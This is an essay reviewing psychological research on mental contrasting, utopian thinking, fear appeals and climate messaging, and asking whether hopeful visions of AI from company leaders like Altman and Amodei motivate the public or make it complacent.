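In an invented example, two nurses, Ana and Beth, want to go to medical school, and each studies five hours a week for the entrance exam. Ana has done well in similar exams and thinks she will probably get in. Beth has never studied chemistry, the exam is in three weeks, and she thinks she has almost no chance. Both imagine opening the letter that offers them a place, and then the night shifts that leave them too tired to study. Ana decides she can manage the shifts, swaps two of them and studies ten hours a week. Beth sees that she can't catch up in time, stops studying, and applies for a specialist nursing course instead. If they had imagined only the letter, both would probably have kept studying five hours a week.

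Their combined effort is ten hours either way, and the experiment had a similar result. About half of the 63 students contrasted, and the rest imagined only the good things. The two groups were equally committed to their wishes on average, but commitment depended much more on expectations among those who contrasted. When they expected success, their blood pressure rose during the exercise and they ended up more committed than the students who imagined only the good things. When they expected failure, their blood pressure fell and they tended to end up less committed. Expectations did not affect blood pressure in this way among the students who imagined only the good things.

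In a second experiment, Oettingen and colleagues had 116 economics students give a five-minute talk to a camera, and again energy and performance rose with expectations in the students who contrasted. They also cite a study of school pupils who contrasted the idea of excelling at mathematics with obstacles such as feeling lazy. Two weeks later, those who had believed they could do it had better grades than similar pupils who had thought only about the future or only about the obstacles.

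Mental contrasting therefore helps people put their effort where they think it will work. That is an advantage only if their expectations are about right. If Beth had underestimated herself, the exercise would have kept her out of medical school. An essay on AI that gave obstacles as much room as benefits might likewise motivate readers who think the problems can be solved and discourage those who don't. Amodei names obstacles, such as slow clinical trials, but few that most of his readers could do anything about.

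People can also contrast a future they fear with the present, which is closer to what Jonas had in mind. Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that when people imagined a bad future and then the good things in the present that stood in its way, their commitment again varied with their expectations. One of their studies examined a social question, tolerance of immigrants, among 158 school students in East Berlin. Other researchers have since tried contrasting the present with ideal societies.

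### How well does contrasting work?

Two meta-analyses have pooled the trials. Both use Hedges' g, which is the difference, in standard deviations, between people who used the method and people who didn't. At a g of 0.3, about 62% of those who used the method did better than the average person who didn't.

*Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (Cross and Sheffield, 2019) combined studies of 1,528 people who were trying to improve their health. Mental contrasting had an effect size of 0.28 up to four weeks later and 0.38 up to three months later, though only five studies ran that long.

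*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) covers a method in which people do mental contrasting and then make a plan of the form "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". Across 24 studies and 15,907 people, the average effect was 0.34. The average excludes experiments done only in the laboratory, so the results come from schools, hospitals and ordinary life.

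The real effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak or no results were rarer in the data than expected, which usually means researchers did not publish them. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard method, the effect fell to 0.24. The effect was also smaller, though not significantly, when researchers used objective measures such as attendance (0.27) instead of asking people how they had done (0.40).

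The two largest studies, which had the most discouraging results, tested an eight-minute online exercise on 13,909 people taking internet courses, 87% of everyone in the meta-analysis. The effects on course completion were 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. The overall average is still 0.34 because Wang and colleagues assumed that the true effect varies between settings, which gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. The same exercise helped people finish their courses in individualist cultures but not in collectivist ones, so some people may benefit even though the average effect is near zero. Exercises led by a person worked better (0.47) than ones people did alone from a document (0.28). Reading a vision of the future online is much like working alone from a document, but without any instruction to think about obstacles.

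These trials don't test the whole theory either. It predicts that contrasting helps people who expect to succeed and makes others give up. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of contrasting between people with higher expectations (0.30) and lower ones (0.48). But only nine studies recorded expectations, and the average in each was above the middle of the scale, because researchers usually told people to choose goals they could reach. The evidence that contrasting makes doubters give up still comes mostly from experiments like the one Oettingen ran in Hamburg.

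The trials also don't show that fantasies do harm, since they compare contrasting with no treatment or with other advice, not with pure fantasy. The case against fantasies depends on the smaller studies described above, and Oettingen is an author of all the main ones. She is also an author of at least ten of the 21 articles that Wang and colleagues pooled. Her involvement is no reason to dismiss the work, but a large independent study would add more than another small one from her group.

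### From persons to societies

Many people steer AI together, so a finding about job hunters matters here only if it also holds for whole societies. Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues, including Oettingen, suggested that it does in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses* (2014). They reasoned that if a whole culture imagines an ideal future, its people will prepare less for trouble and take more risks, and the economy will suffer.

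They measured positive thinking with a computer program that counts words of different types. A text scored higher the more it used pleasant words, such as "happy", and future-tense verbs, and lower the more it used unpleasant words, such as "sad", and past-tense verbs. As a check, they had two people rate half of the texts by hand. The ratings agreed well with the program on presidential speeches (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on newspaper articles (0.49).

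They applied the measure to 99 articles about the financial crisis from *USA Today*, one for each week from August 2007 to June 2009. The more positive the article, the more the Dow Jones index of share prices tended to fall from that week to the next. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of −0.26, which can be read much like a correlation) and weaker after a month (−0.18, which could be chance). Earlier falls in the index did not predict more positive articles.

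They then scored the 21 inaugural addresses that US presidents gave between 1933 and 2009. More positive addresses preceded worse economic results over the next four years, measured by national output and unemployment together. This link was much stronger (−0.55), and it held when they removed Franklin Roosevelt's first term, an outlier.

In these texts, hopeful words tended to come before bad economic news, which makes it less likely that the two are linked because people start talking hopefully when the economy has just got worse. The results don't show that the words, or any mood behind them, caused the decline, and Sevincer and colleagues say that their design allows no conclusion about causes. Something else could produce both. One of their examples is a February 2009 article about the chief executive of General Motors and his "unshakable belief that things will get better soon enough".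 The company went bankrupt less than four months later. The newspaper presumably wrote about his confidence because the company was already in serious trouble, and that trouble could explain both the hopeful article and the bad news that followed.

The measure also poorly matches what Oettingen means by a fantasy. A writer who says that house prices will fall gets credit for using the future tense, and one who hopes for a recovery but lists everything in its way may also score well. A president who calmly expects success in an inaugural address would look the same as one who daydreams about it, although the studies of individuals found that expectation and fantasy predict opposite results.

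The study of presidents covers only 21 addresses, and wars, oil prices and central banks affect an economy far more directly than a speech does. Sevincer and colleagues also measured growth as the absolute change in output from one inauguration to the next, not the percentage change. The American economy was many times larger in 2005 than in 1937, so later presidents tend to show bigger gains whatever they said. If the style of inaugural addresses also drifted over those decades, the two trends could produce a correlation even if the speeches had no effect. Unemployment is already a percentage, so the result for it doesn't have this flaw, but that result is weaker (−0.45).

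Other writers on the economy think optimism helps. Wood's *The Politics of Economic Leadership* analyses presidents' remarks about the economy from the Second World War to George W. Bush's first term, and concludes that their words can affect consumer confidence, business investment and interest rates. The Economist's *Pessimism is world's main economic problem* argues that when the future looks darker, households and firms put off decisions that are expensive to reverse, which slows the economy. Both ideas are plausible, but they face the same difficulty as Sevincer's, which is that good prospects also make people hopeful.

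To separate the two, a researcher needs something that changes people's mood without changing the economy. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, describes how the economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel used presidential elections, because people who voted for the winner become more hopeful than people who voted for the loser. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou used elections to study spending. According to Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending*, they found that Donald Trump's voters became more optimistic about the economy after he won but spent no more than before.

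## Do visions of a better society lead people to act?

Most of the people Oettingen studied imagined something they could get largely through their own efforts, such as a good grade or a job. Nobody can bring about a better society alone, and most people who work for one don't expect to see it finished. Since the late 2010s, social psychologists, several of them at the University of Melbourne, have tested what happens when people imagine a better society.

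They start from a theory by the sociologist Ruth Levitas. In *The Concept of Utopia* (1990), she proposed that imagining an ideal society can serve three functions:

- Change: people treat the ideal as a goal and work towards it.
- Criticism: people use the ideal as a standard and see more clearly what is wrong with the society they have.
- Compensation: people escape into the ideal, which makes the present easier to bear.

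A tenant in a damp flat might imagine a city where everyone has a decent home. She could then join a campaign for new housing, grow angrier with the council, or just enjoy the daydream. Compensation, the last of these, is close to complacency, but a complacent tenant skips the campaign meeting because she thinks the new homes are on their way, not because the daydream is more pleasant.

### Imagining an ideal society

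*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) looked for all three functions. It began with a questionnaire, given to one British and two American samples, on how often people think about ideal societies and whether they see value in doing so. People who scored high were less satisfied with their society, less inclined to defend it as fair, and more willing to act to change it. They were also more prone to escapism. A survey like this can't show whether the utopian thinking or the discontent came first.

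In one experiment, researchers asked some Americans to write about their "ideal or best possible society" and others to reflect on society as it is. Those who wrote about the ideal became less satisfied with their own society and less inclined to defend it, and said they would do more to change it. They became no more escapist. This is good support for the mobilisation hypothesis, but only at the weakest grade of evidence, because nobody checked what the participants did later. The participants also imagined the society themselves, so they were unlikely to dislike it, whereas someone who reads an essay by Altman or Amodei gets another person's ideal, which they may not share.

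A third study tested whether mental contrasting explains the effect. Some participants imagined the ideal and then compared the present with it, some imagined only the ideal, and some thought about the present before the ideal. Fernando and colleagues presented the result as evidence that utopian thinking works through contrasting. Two of the team, Kashima and Fernando, later described it more cautiously in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*. They reported that contrasting did no better than imagining the ideal alone, though both did better than the reversed order.

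According to Oettingen's theory, people who only imagine the ideal should try less hard than people who also contrast it with the present. Perhaps people asked only to imagine the ideal make the contrast anyway. Someone writing about a city without homelessness has probably walked past a person sleeping in a doorway that week, and may think of it. But the result would be the same if contrasting added nothing and starting with the present discouraged people. Kashima and Fernando ask for further tests.

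### A green city and a high-technology city

The kind of society people imagine may matter as much as the act of imagining it. *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, compared two common kinds of utopia. Both address the problem that people can want more than the available resources can provide. A high-technology utopia solves it by producing enough that nobody goes without, and an ecological one by having people want less and share what there is.

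Participants read a short description of one of the two cities, imagined living there and wrote a few sentences about it. The ecological city runs on clean energy, leaves room for plants and animals, and has "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". In the high-technology city, people enjoy "a sophisticated, abundant lifestyle free of material limitations" and live alongside robots that meet almost every need. A control group described an ordinary day in their own lives. The description of the high-technology city never mentions AI, but it closely resembles the future Altman described some years later in "The Gentle Singularity".

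For the first experiment, the team recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants who had read about a city rated how much they liked it. All participants answered nine questions about Levitas's functions, such as whether they felt "a strong urge to do something about the current world". They then learned that they would receive a $1 bonus and could give any part of it to four charities: the Sierra Club (an environmental group), the Public Broadcasting Service, the Salvation Army and the Cancer Society.

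The three groups did not differ clearly on any of the functions. Desire for change averaged 5.13 out of 7 in the ecological city group, 5.08 in the high-technology city group and 4.73 in the ordinary day group, and differences that small could be chance in a study of this size. When the team took liking into account, people who liked the ecological city more also wanted more strongly to change society, but liking the high-technology city made no clear difference.

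Donations clearly followed the same pattern only for the Sierra Club. Each extra point of liking for the ecological city roughly doubled the odds that a person donated to the Sierra Club, while liking the high-technology city was not linked to donating. There was a weaker hint of the pattern for public broadcasting and none for the other two charities. People who liked either city more also felt more like escaping into it, so liking the ecological city was linked to two of Levitas's functions.

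The second experiment, with 288 people, also measured participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people's contributions can make a difference to a collective goal. This measure suits utopias better than confidence in success does, because people can believe that contributions help while doubting that the goal will ever be reached. Fernando and colleagues asked, for instance, whether ordinary people could help create the city. They also asked participants how hard they tried to improve the environment, the economy and their own lives, and how likely they were to do ten things for the environment in the next year, such as signing a petition or giving money. The table shows the average scores out of 7.

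| | Ecological city | High-technology city | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to act for the environment | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Strives for the environment | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Strives for the economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |
| Strives for own quality of life | 4.38 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Ordinary people can help | 5.12 | 4.43 | not asked |
| Liking for the city | 5.54 | 4.25 | not asked |

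People who had read about the ecological city were more willing to act for the environment than either of the other groups. They also tried harder to help the environment than the ordinary-day group, though not clearly harder than the high-technology group. They had more faith in what ordinary people could do, and people with more of this faith tried harder to help the environment, especially if they liked the city. Fernando and colleagues had expected liking the city to also strengthen the link between this faith and the ten actions, but it did not do so reliably.

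### Why the high-technology city didn't move people

Fernando and colleagues suggest several reasons. Earlier research had found that people expect technology to keep advancing if things carry on as they are, so people may not think their help is needed to bring about a high-technology future. Most people can't help develop advanced technology, whereas anyone can recycle or sign a petition. People may also think they won't live to see such a future. The ecological city, by contrast, requires society to change course, so imagining it may lead people to think about what stands in the way.

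If this explanation is right, Altman's essay gives people two reasons to do nothing, because it describes the takeoff as already under way and gives the public little role in it.

But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different cities, but could not control who liked them. People who like a green city often already care about the environment and give to the Sierra Club, so the link between liking and donating might have been just as strong if they had never read the description. The results about liking in the first experiment also come from only 82 people, since the rest described an ordinary day, and Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that this study was too small.

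The printed figures for the second experiment are also puzzling, because they imply that liking mattered more for the high-technology city. This is probably a slip, since the other results make sense only if the team reversed the coding of the two groups in that analysis.

Several of the study's measures also favoured the ecological city. Signing an environmental petition, for example, helps bring about a green city but has little to do with getting robots. Fernando and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking about the economy and including a medical charity, but they accept that someone inspired by the high-technology city might want to study a technology or donate to its development. *Imagining Better Societies*, by Badaan, Jost and colleagues, adds that the high-technology city might have affected what people buy or how they vote. Most of these actions would advance technology rather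 than steer it, but voting would be a way of steering.

The wording of the descriptions may explain part of the difference in participative efficacy. The ecological city's inhabitants have a job to do, since they are "careful to ensure that these habitats are preserved and looked after", while in the high-technology city the machines do the work. A fairer test would add a high-technology city whose residents decide together what the machines are for. If people who read about that city believed that they could help, it would suggest that giving readers a role matters, and writers with hopeful visions of AI could do that.

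The experiments also do not support the complacency hypothesis. Fernando and colleagues describe the high-technology city as eliciting low motivation, but people who read about it scored about the same as people who had described an ordinary day, and slightly higher on most measures. The vision did not mobilise them, at least towards the goals the researchers measured, but there is no sign that it made them do less.

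### Warmth

Fernando and colleagues also asked participants what life in each city would be like. Participants expected life in the ecological city to be warmer, more peaceful and fairer, even after the analysis controlled for how much they liked the city. They rated life in the high-technology city as less warm than their own ordinary lives.

Whether people act may depend more on the society they imagine than on the technology. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which 595 people in all imagined society in 2050 after a particular change. In one study, the world had dealt with climate change; in others, governments had relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana, or a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how the future society would differ from today's in its problems (such as crime and inequality), development (such as education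 and technology), values, and the character of its people. They also said what they thought or intended to do now about the change.

Support for a change was most consistently linked to benevolence, meaning how much warmer and more moral people thought the change would make others. This held across very different issues, which is unusual in research of this kind. But the studies averaged about 74 people each, and support could be causing the belief, since someone who already wants to legalise marijuana will probably imagine that users are nice.

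Company leaders' lists of benefits are mostly about development. Going by Bain's results, readers might care more about whether people would treat each other better. Altman's remark that people will go on loving their families, which Mowshowitz dismissed, might do more to win readers over than Altman's forecasts about robots. In that remark Altman is promising only that warmth will not decline, but many people seem to expect that it will. Kashima and Fernando report that people in several cultures expect future societies to be more competent and less warm.

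People may not want unlimited abundance either. In research that Kashima and Fernando describe, people in up to 27 countries rated how much freedom, equality, technological advance and other good things their ideal society would have. On a scale from 0 to 100, country averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. All were below the maximum, which is roughly what a promise of limitless intelligence and energy offers.

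### From imagining to activism

Laboratory studies can't show whether a vision still matters to participants after the study ends. In *From imagination to activism*, Bleh, Masson and colleagues (2024) followed people who had gone to practise and discuss visions of a better society at either a week-long climate camp in Germany in August 2019 or a five-day online conference, "Future for All", a year later. They surveyed participants just before and just after each event, and again five months after the camp and 13 months after the conference.

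They asked how clear a picture people had of a socially and ecologically just society, and how willing people were to make sacrifices for the cause, such as breaking the law and accepting the consequences, or doing unpaid work that would make life more stressful. The before-and-after comparison covered 442 people across both events.

People who came away with a clearer picture did not generally come away more willing to act. The correlation between the two changes was 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. But a clearer picture was associated with a stronger belief that the movement could change society and a stronger attachment to it, and each of these was associated with more willingness to act. Both indirect links were weak, at about 0.05 on the scale of a correlation. They were still present five months after the camp, but not 13 months after the conference. Bleh and colleagues speculate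 that the pandemic may have made the movement look powerless by then.

In two of their analyses, once they had accounted for these two links, people with a clearer picture of a better society were slightly less willing to act. They suggest that a vivid ideal can also show people how far away it is. The visions seem to have encouraged action among people who felt part of a group that could achieve them.

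Participative efficacy, which Fernando and colleagues thought explained why the green city motivated people, made no difference when Bleh and colleagues measured it at the conference. But Fernando's team asked whether ordinary people could help, while Bleh's asked people whether they personally could contribute to what the movement achieved. Committed activists may also have made up their minds about this long before the conference. The idea that readers need to see a role for themselves is plausible, but only one experiment supports it, and no field evidence does.

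These studies had no comparison group, so the camp's protests, friendships and speakers could have produced the changes. Nearly all the participants were also on the political left and already involved. They resemble people who join an AI safety campaign more than they resemble Altman's 600,000 readers.

### Weaker results

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, asked 413 Americans to imagine a future in which the world had dealt with climate change, to imagine one in which it had not, or to do neither. People who imagined the good future chose three pictures of it, such as solar panels or a thriving coral reef, and described it for at least three minutes. They were then more willing to protest, donate or cut their own energy use than people who had done no task (4.01 against 3.63 out of 7).

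The team repeated the experiment with about 440 people, registering its predictions in advance and adding a group who thought about the state of the climate today. This time, imagining the good future had no overall effect. It made people more hopeful, which was associated with more willingness to act, but also less afraid, which was associated with less willingness. People who imagined the good future scored 3.62, compared with 3.35 for those who did no task, 3.93 for those who thought about the present and 3.96 for those who imagined disaster. Part of the gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from simply spending five minutes thinking about climate change.

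*What could be?* (Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) draws on four experiments with 1,078 people in total, on economic inequality, climate change and gun laws. Only some participants were asked to imagine a future in which the issue had been resolved, and doing so had few effects. Most participants already supported the cause, which may have left little room to move them, but these null results still rest on more evidence than most of the positive findings do.

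The team looked instead for different kinds of thinker among the 509 people who had imagined the future. Following Levitas's theory, they expected to find critics, changers and escapists, but found only the changers. This group described a fairer future that seemed possible, and they were less satisfied with the present and more willing to act. A second group imagined something ominous, although the instructions had asked for a future in which the problem was solved. A third group's visions were neutral, and its members had as little hope as the second group. These results don't show that a more hopeful vision would have led the gloomier participants to act, since people who are ready to act may find a good future easier to imagine. They do suggest that writers can't count on readers to picture the future they are offered.

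Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues also report an experiment by Bird and others in which supporters of climate justice felt less exhausted after imagining an ideal future but did not take more collective action. This is close to what Levitas meant by compensation. The relief may help campaigners who would otherwise burn out, but nobody has shown that it leads them to do more later.

*Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action*, a review, gives a more optimistic account. It concludes that imagining a sustainable future increases people's intentions to help the environment, but only if they like the imagined world, feel hope, believe that a group can bring that world about, and identify with a movement that is trying to do so.

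### Whose ideal?

Levitas's theory leaves open what kind of change people will seek. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven survey datasets collected in the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2023. In the United States, people at both ends of the political spectrum thought about ideal societies somewhat more than people in the middle. In Australia, utopian thinking was more common on the left, but the more recent surveys increasingly resembled the American ones.

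They point out that some experiments on utopian thinking described societies with left-leaning features, such as biodiversity and a diverse population. When participants in those experiments become less willing to defend the status quo, the cause may be the utopia's politics rather than utopian thinking itself. The green city in *Greens or Space Invaders* probably has the same problem.

*(Im)possible Worlds*, Panayiotou's (2020) doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, found that imagining an ideal world, rather than a realistic one, made liberals less supportive of the existing social and political system and conservatives more supportive. But in two studies just before the 2016 US presidential election and the 2017 British general election, imagining an ideal world lowered support for the system among people of all political views. Perhaps it is more likely to have this effect when change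 already seems possible.

Panayiotou also tested a worry, which he traces to the philosopher Karl Popper, that utopias encourage violence against people who don't fit in. In two studies, people with idealistic beliefs about social change were more likely to support verbal and physical violence against opposing groups, while people with realistic beliefs were less likely to. Three further experiments gave the worry only partial support.

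## Does hope or fear do more for health and climate?

Most experiments on imagined societies involved a few hundred people and ended by asking what they intended to do. Researchers in health and climate have studied hopeful and frightening messages for longer and on far more people. Work on frightening health messages goes back to 1953, and one recent climate experiment reached about 340,000 people. Some studies also recorded what people did.

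Neither field closely matches AI. Health messages usually promote something one person can do and benefit from, such as getting vaccinated. Climate change is more like AI, because nobody can solve it alone, most remedies are laws and investments, and some people hope technology will make those remedies unnecessary.

### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that warns people of the harm they will suffer unless they do what it recommends. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes a 1953 study in which the psychologists Janis and Feshbach found that people defend themselves against such messages by avoiding thinking about the subject, becoming hostile to whoever is warning them, or forgetting the message and playing down the danger.

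Later theories try to explain why some people act and others look away. The account by Witte, a communication researcher, runs roughly as follows:

1. The reader judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems minor, she ignores the message.
2. If it seems serious, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
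3. If she thinks both are true, she deals with the danger by taking the action.
4. If she doubts either, she deals with her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying it or getting angry.

A leaflet about tetanus raises response efficacy by saying that the vaccine is the best protection. A leaflet urging people with bulimia to seek help raises self-efficacy by telling them that talking to someone will be easy. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) supported the account, finding that strong warnings changed behaviour most when the message also gave people confidence in the response, and produced the most defensiveness when it did not.

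So in this theory, fear works only when people also have a kind of hope. Oettingen's mental contrasting is similar, since people who think about an obstacle try harder only if they believe they can overcome it.

### What the trials of fear found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The table gives the average effects as d, which is nearly the same as Hedges' g.

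| Type of message | Effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| No such statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |

These averages combine attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and many of the studies measured no behaviour.

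Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear backfired on average, although some versions of the theory predict that it will when the message offers no reassurance. Individual experiments have still backfired. In one by Nyhan and others, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children meant to promote vaccination strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones.

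Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter criteria and included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31). They advise against threatening people unless a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

The two results can both be right. An audience may already have the reassurance that a message leaves out, since most smokers know that quitting would help. The people who would react badly to fear are those who see no way out, but most health campaigns recommend something that works.

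*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that said nothing about it. Telling people they could take the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). This suggests that a warning about AI would gain more from evidence that safety tests prevent accidents than from a reminder that writing to a politician is easy.

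I would not rely too heavily on that, because Albarracín also worked on the 2015 analysis and most of the experiments are the same. Only one experiment varied the two kinds of reassurance separately. About 80% of the comparisons concerned health, and the effect for the 11 on the environment was almost zero (0.06). Tannenbaum's figure for environmental and social topics may be higher because it counts attitudes, which are easier to change.

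Effects on behaviour are generally smaller and less certain than effects on intentions. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior*, another meta-analysis, found the largest effects when experiments raised people's sense of risk and both kinds of efficacy together. The effect was then 0.98 on intentions and 0.45 on behaviour. Most of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reported favourable effects on outcomes such as attitudes and intentions, but only one measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

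### Gains and losses

Researchers also study gain and loss framing, in which messages recommend the same action but describe either the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it. "If you floss, you will keep your teeth" is a gain frame, and "if you don't floss, you will lose them" is a loss frame. Fear appeals are loss frames. Prospect theory, a theory of how people make choices, holds that a loss affects people more than missing out on an equal gain, which might seem to favour fear.

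The evidence is mixed. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies and 21,656 people in which messages about the benefits of acting (gain frames) were more persuasive for preventing disease, but it also cites researchers who found the opposite. Some psychologists expected fear to work best for tests that might bring bad news, such as cancer screening, because people are more willing to take risks when they face a loss. Tannenbaum and colleagues found only a small difference in that direction (0.35 against 0.27), which could be due to chance.

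A frightening message can work better than no message but less well than a hopeful one, so an advantage for gain frames would not contradict the meta-analyses of fear. But the hopeful messages in these studies offer a benefit to people who act. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman promises cheap intelligence and energy whether or not the reader does anything, so we can learn little about the essay's effects from studies of gain frames.

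### Good news about emissions

Climate researchers have long disagreed about tone. Some warn that frightening messages make people feel helpless, while others think that people who lose sight of the threat become complacent (Troy, 2025, *Can you picture it*). Conservationists mostly favour optimism, but *Neither hope nor fear* (Kidd, Bekessy and Garrard, 2019) found little evidence that optimistic messages change what people do.

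In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested how people respond to such news by giving 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message did not strengthen people's belief that action works, although campaigners had hoped that signs of progress would do so. Compared with the pessimistic message, it made people feel less at risk and less distressed, which made them less motivated to help.

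This is the most direct evidence so far for the complacency hypothesis, because the message lowered motivation by making the danger feel smaller. But the finding comes from comparing good news with bad news, so good news may have relaxed people, bad news may have alarmed them, or both. Only a comparison with the neutral message could separate these explanations. The study also measured motivation, not behaviour.

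The kind of fear may matter too. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University measured ten emotions in 418 British people and found that those who felt fearful supported climate policies more, while those who felt dread supported them less (*Climate policy support is linked to emotions*, 2026). The researchers describe dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, and suggest that it leaves people feeling powerless. If they are right, warnings that AI is both terrible and unstoppable would be a poor way to win support for rules. But the study only measured how people felt that day, so it can't show that the emotions changed their views.

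### The promise of a technical fix

Some positive visions of AI imply that the technology will solve problems that politics has not. Climate researchers have tested the effects of a similar promise, that machines will remove carbon dioxide from the air or that reflecting sunlight will cool the planet. They worry that people who expect a fix will stop supporting cuts in emissions. They call this "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where people who are covered against a loss may take less care to avoid it.

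Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, surveyed 984 American adults and had some of them read about ways of removing carbon dioxide. Learning about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported climate policies less, which is the route the complacency hypothesis describes. But the analysis found this effect indirectly, through the sense of threat, and such an effect can exist without any clear fall in overall support.

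Kaitlin Raimi, who worked on that study, was later part of a team that found no such effect. The Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* reports that the team had two competing predictions. People might think carbon removal was enough and lose interest in cutting emissions, or they might take the need for such drastic measures as a sign of how bad the problem is. Similarly, a reader who learns that a company is planning for superintelligence may become more worried, even if the company sounds cheerful.

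The largest experiment ran on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* tested whether messages about carbon removal or reflecting sunlight changed people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity, compared with ordinary climate messages. It measured behaviour rather than opinions, and for the most part the messages made no difference.

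The exceptions were messages that used extreme messengers and framings. This matters because visions of AI are often one-sided, and the people who write them are often famous and have a stake in the outcome. A balanced account of a technical fix probably does little harm, but these results don't show that an enthusiastic one is harmless.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Studies differ in the people and outcomes they examine, so it is hard to say whether hope or fear does better overall. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by testing 11 short exercises and messages, all proposed by experts, in one study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature instead.

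The team measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media, and effort on a task that funded tree planting. In the task, participants searched through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished, up to eight, paid for planting one tree.

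| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in place and time | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The approaches that worked best for the first three outcomes each reduced the number of trees people planted. Fear had the largest single effect in the study, but that effect was on sharing a post, the outcome that took the least effort. A campaigner who judged the messages by shares would have chosen the frightening one, even though it lowered support for climate policy among the people she most needed to persuade, those who began with low or moderate belief in climate change.

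The tree-planting result has less worrying explanations. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. After adjusting for time, five other approaches increased it, including telling people that scientists agree about climate change. More than half of the control group finished all eight pages, which left little room for improvement. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that making the consequences vivid may have made planting a tree seem pointless, which is what Witte's theory would predict.

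None of the 11 approaches described a good future, so the experiment doesn't test positive visions. The closest to a hopeful message was an exercise meant to show that collective action works, and it was among those that raised support for policy. The effects on belief and policy support were small. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and policy support about 72, which may have hidden some of the effect, but most of the approaches also did little for policy support among sceptics, who had the most room to change their minds. The team concluded that governments may need to prioritise top-down changes over attempts to change individuals.

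Experts are also poor at guessing what will work. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the American results. The academics did better on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effect on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that hope or fear "works."

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of the same kind, did find some strategies that got people to act, but showing people their carbon footprint was not among them.

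### Two kinds of hope

Much of the disagreement may come from using "hope" both for the belief that a response will work if people carry it out and for the belief that the problem will go away without one. Someone with high blood pressure who hopes the pills will help might take them, while someone who hopes the pressure will come down by itself might not.

Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that distinguished "constructive hope" from "false hope". People with constructive hope agreed with statements such as "humanity will rise to the occasion", while people with false hope agreed that nature would take care of climate change. The researchers also distinguished constructive doubters, who thought that most people were unwilling to act, from fatalistic doubters, who thought that humans could not affect the climate at all.

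Constructive hope and constructive doubt were both associated with more willingness to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies, while false hope and fatalistic doubt were associated with less. So optimists and pessimists could both be active, as long as they thought people's actions would make a difference.

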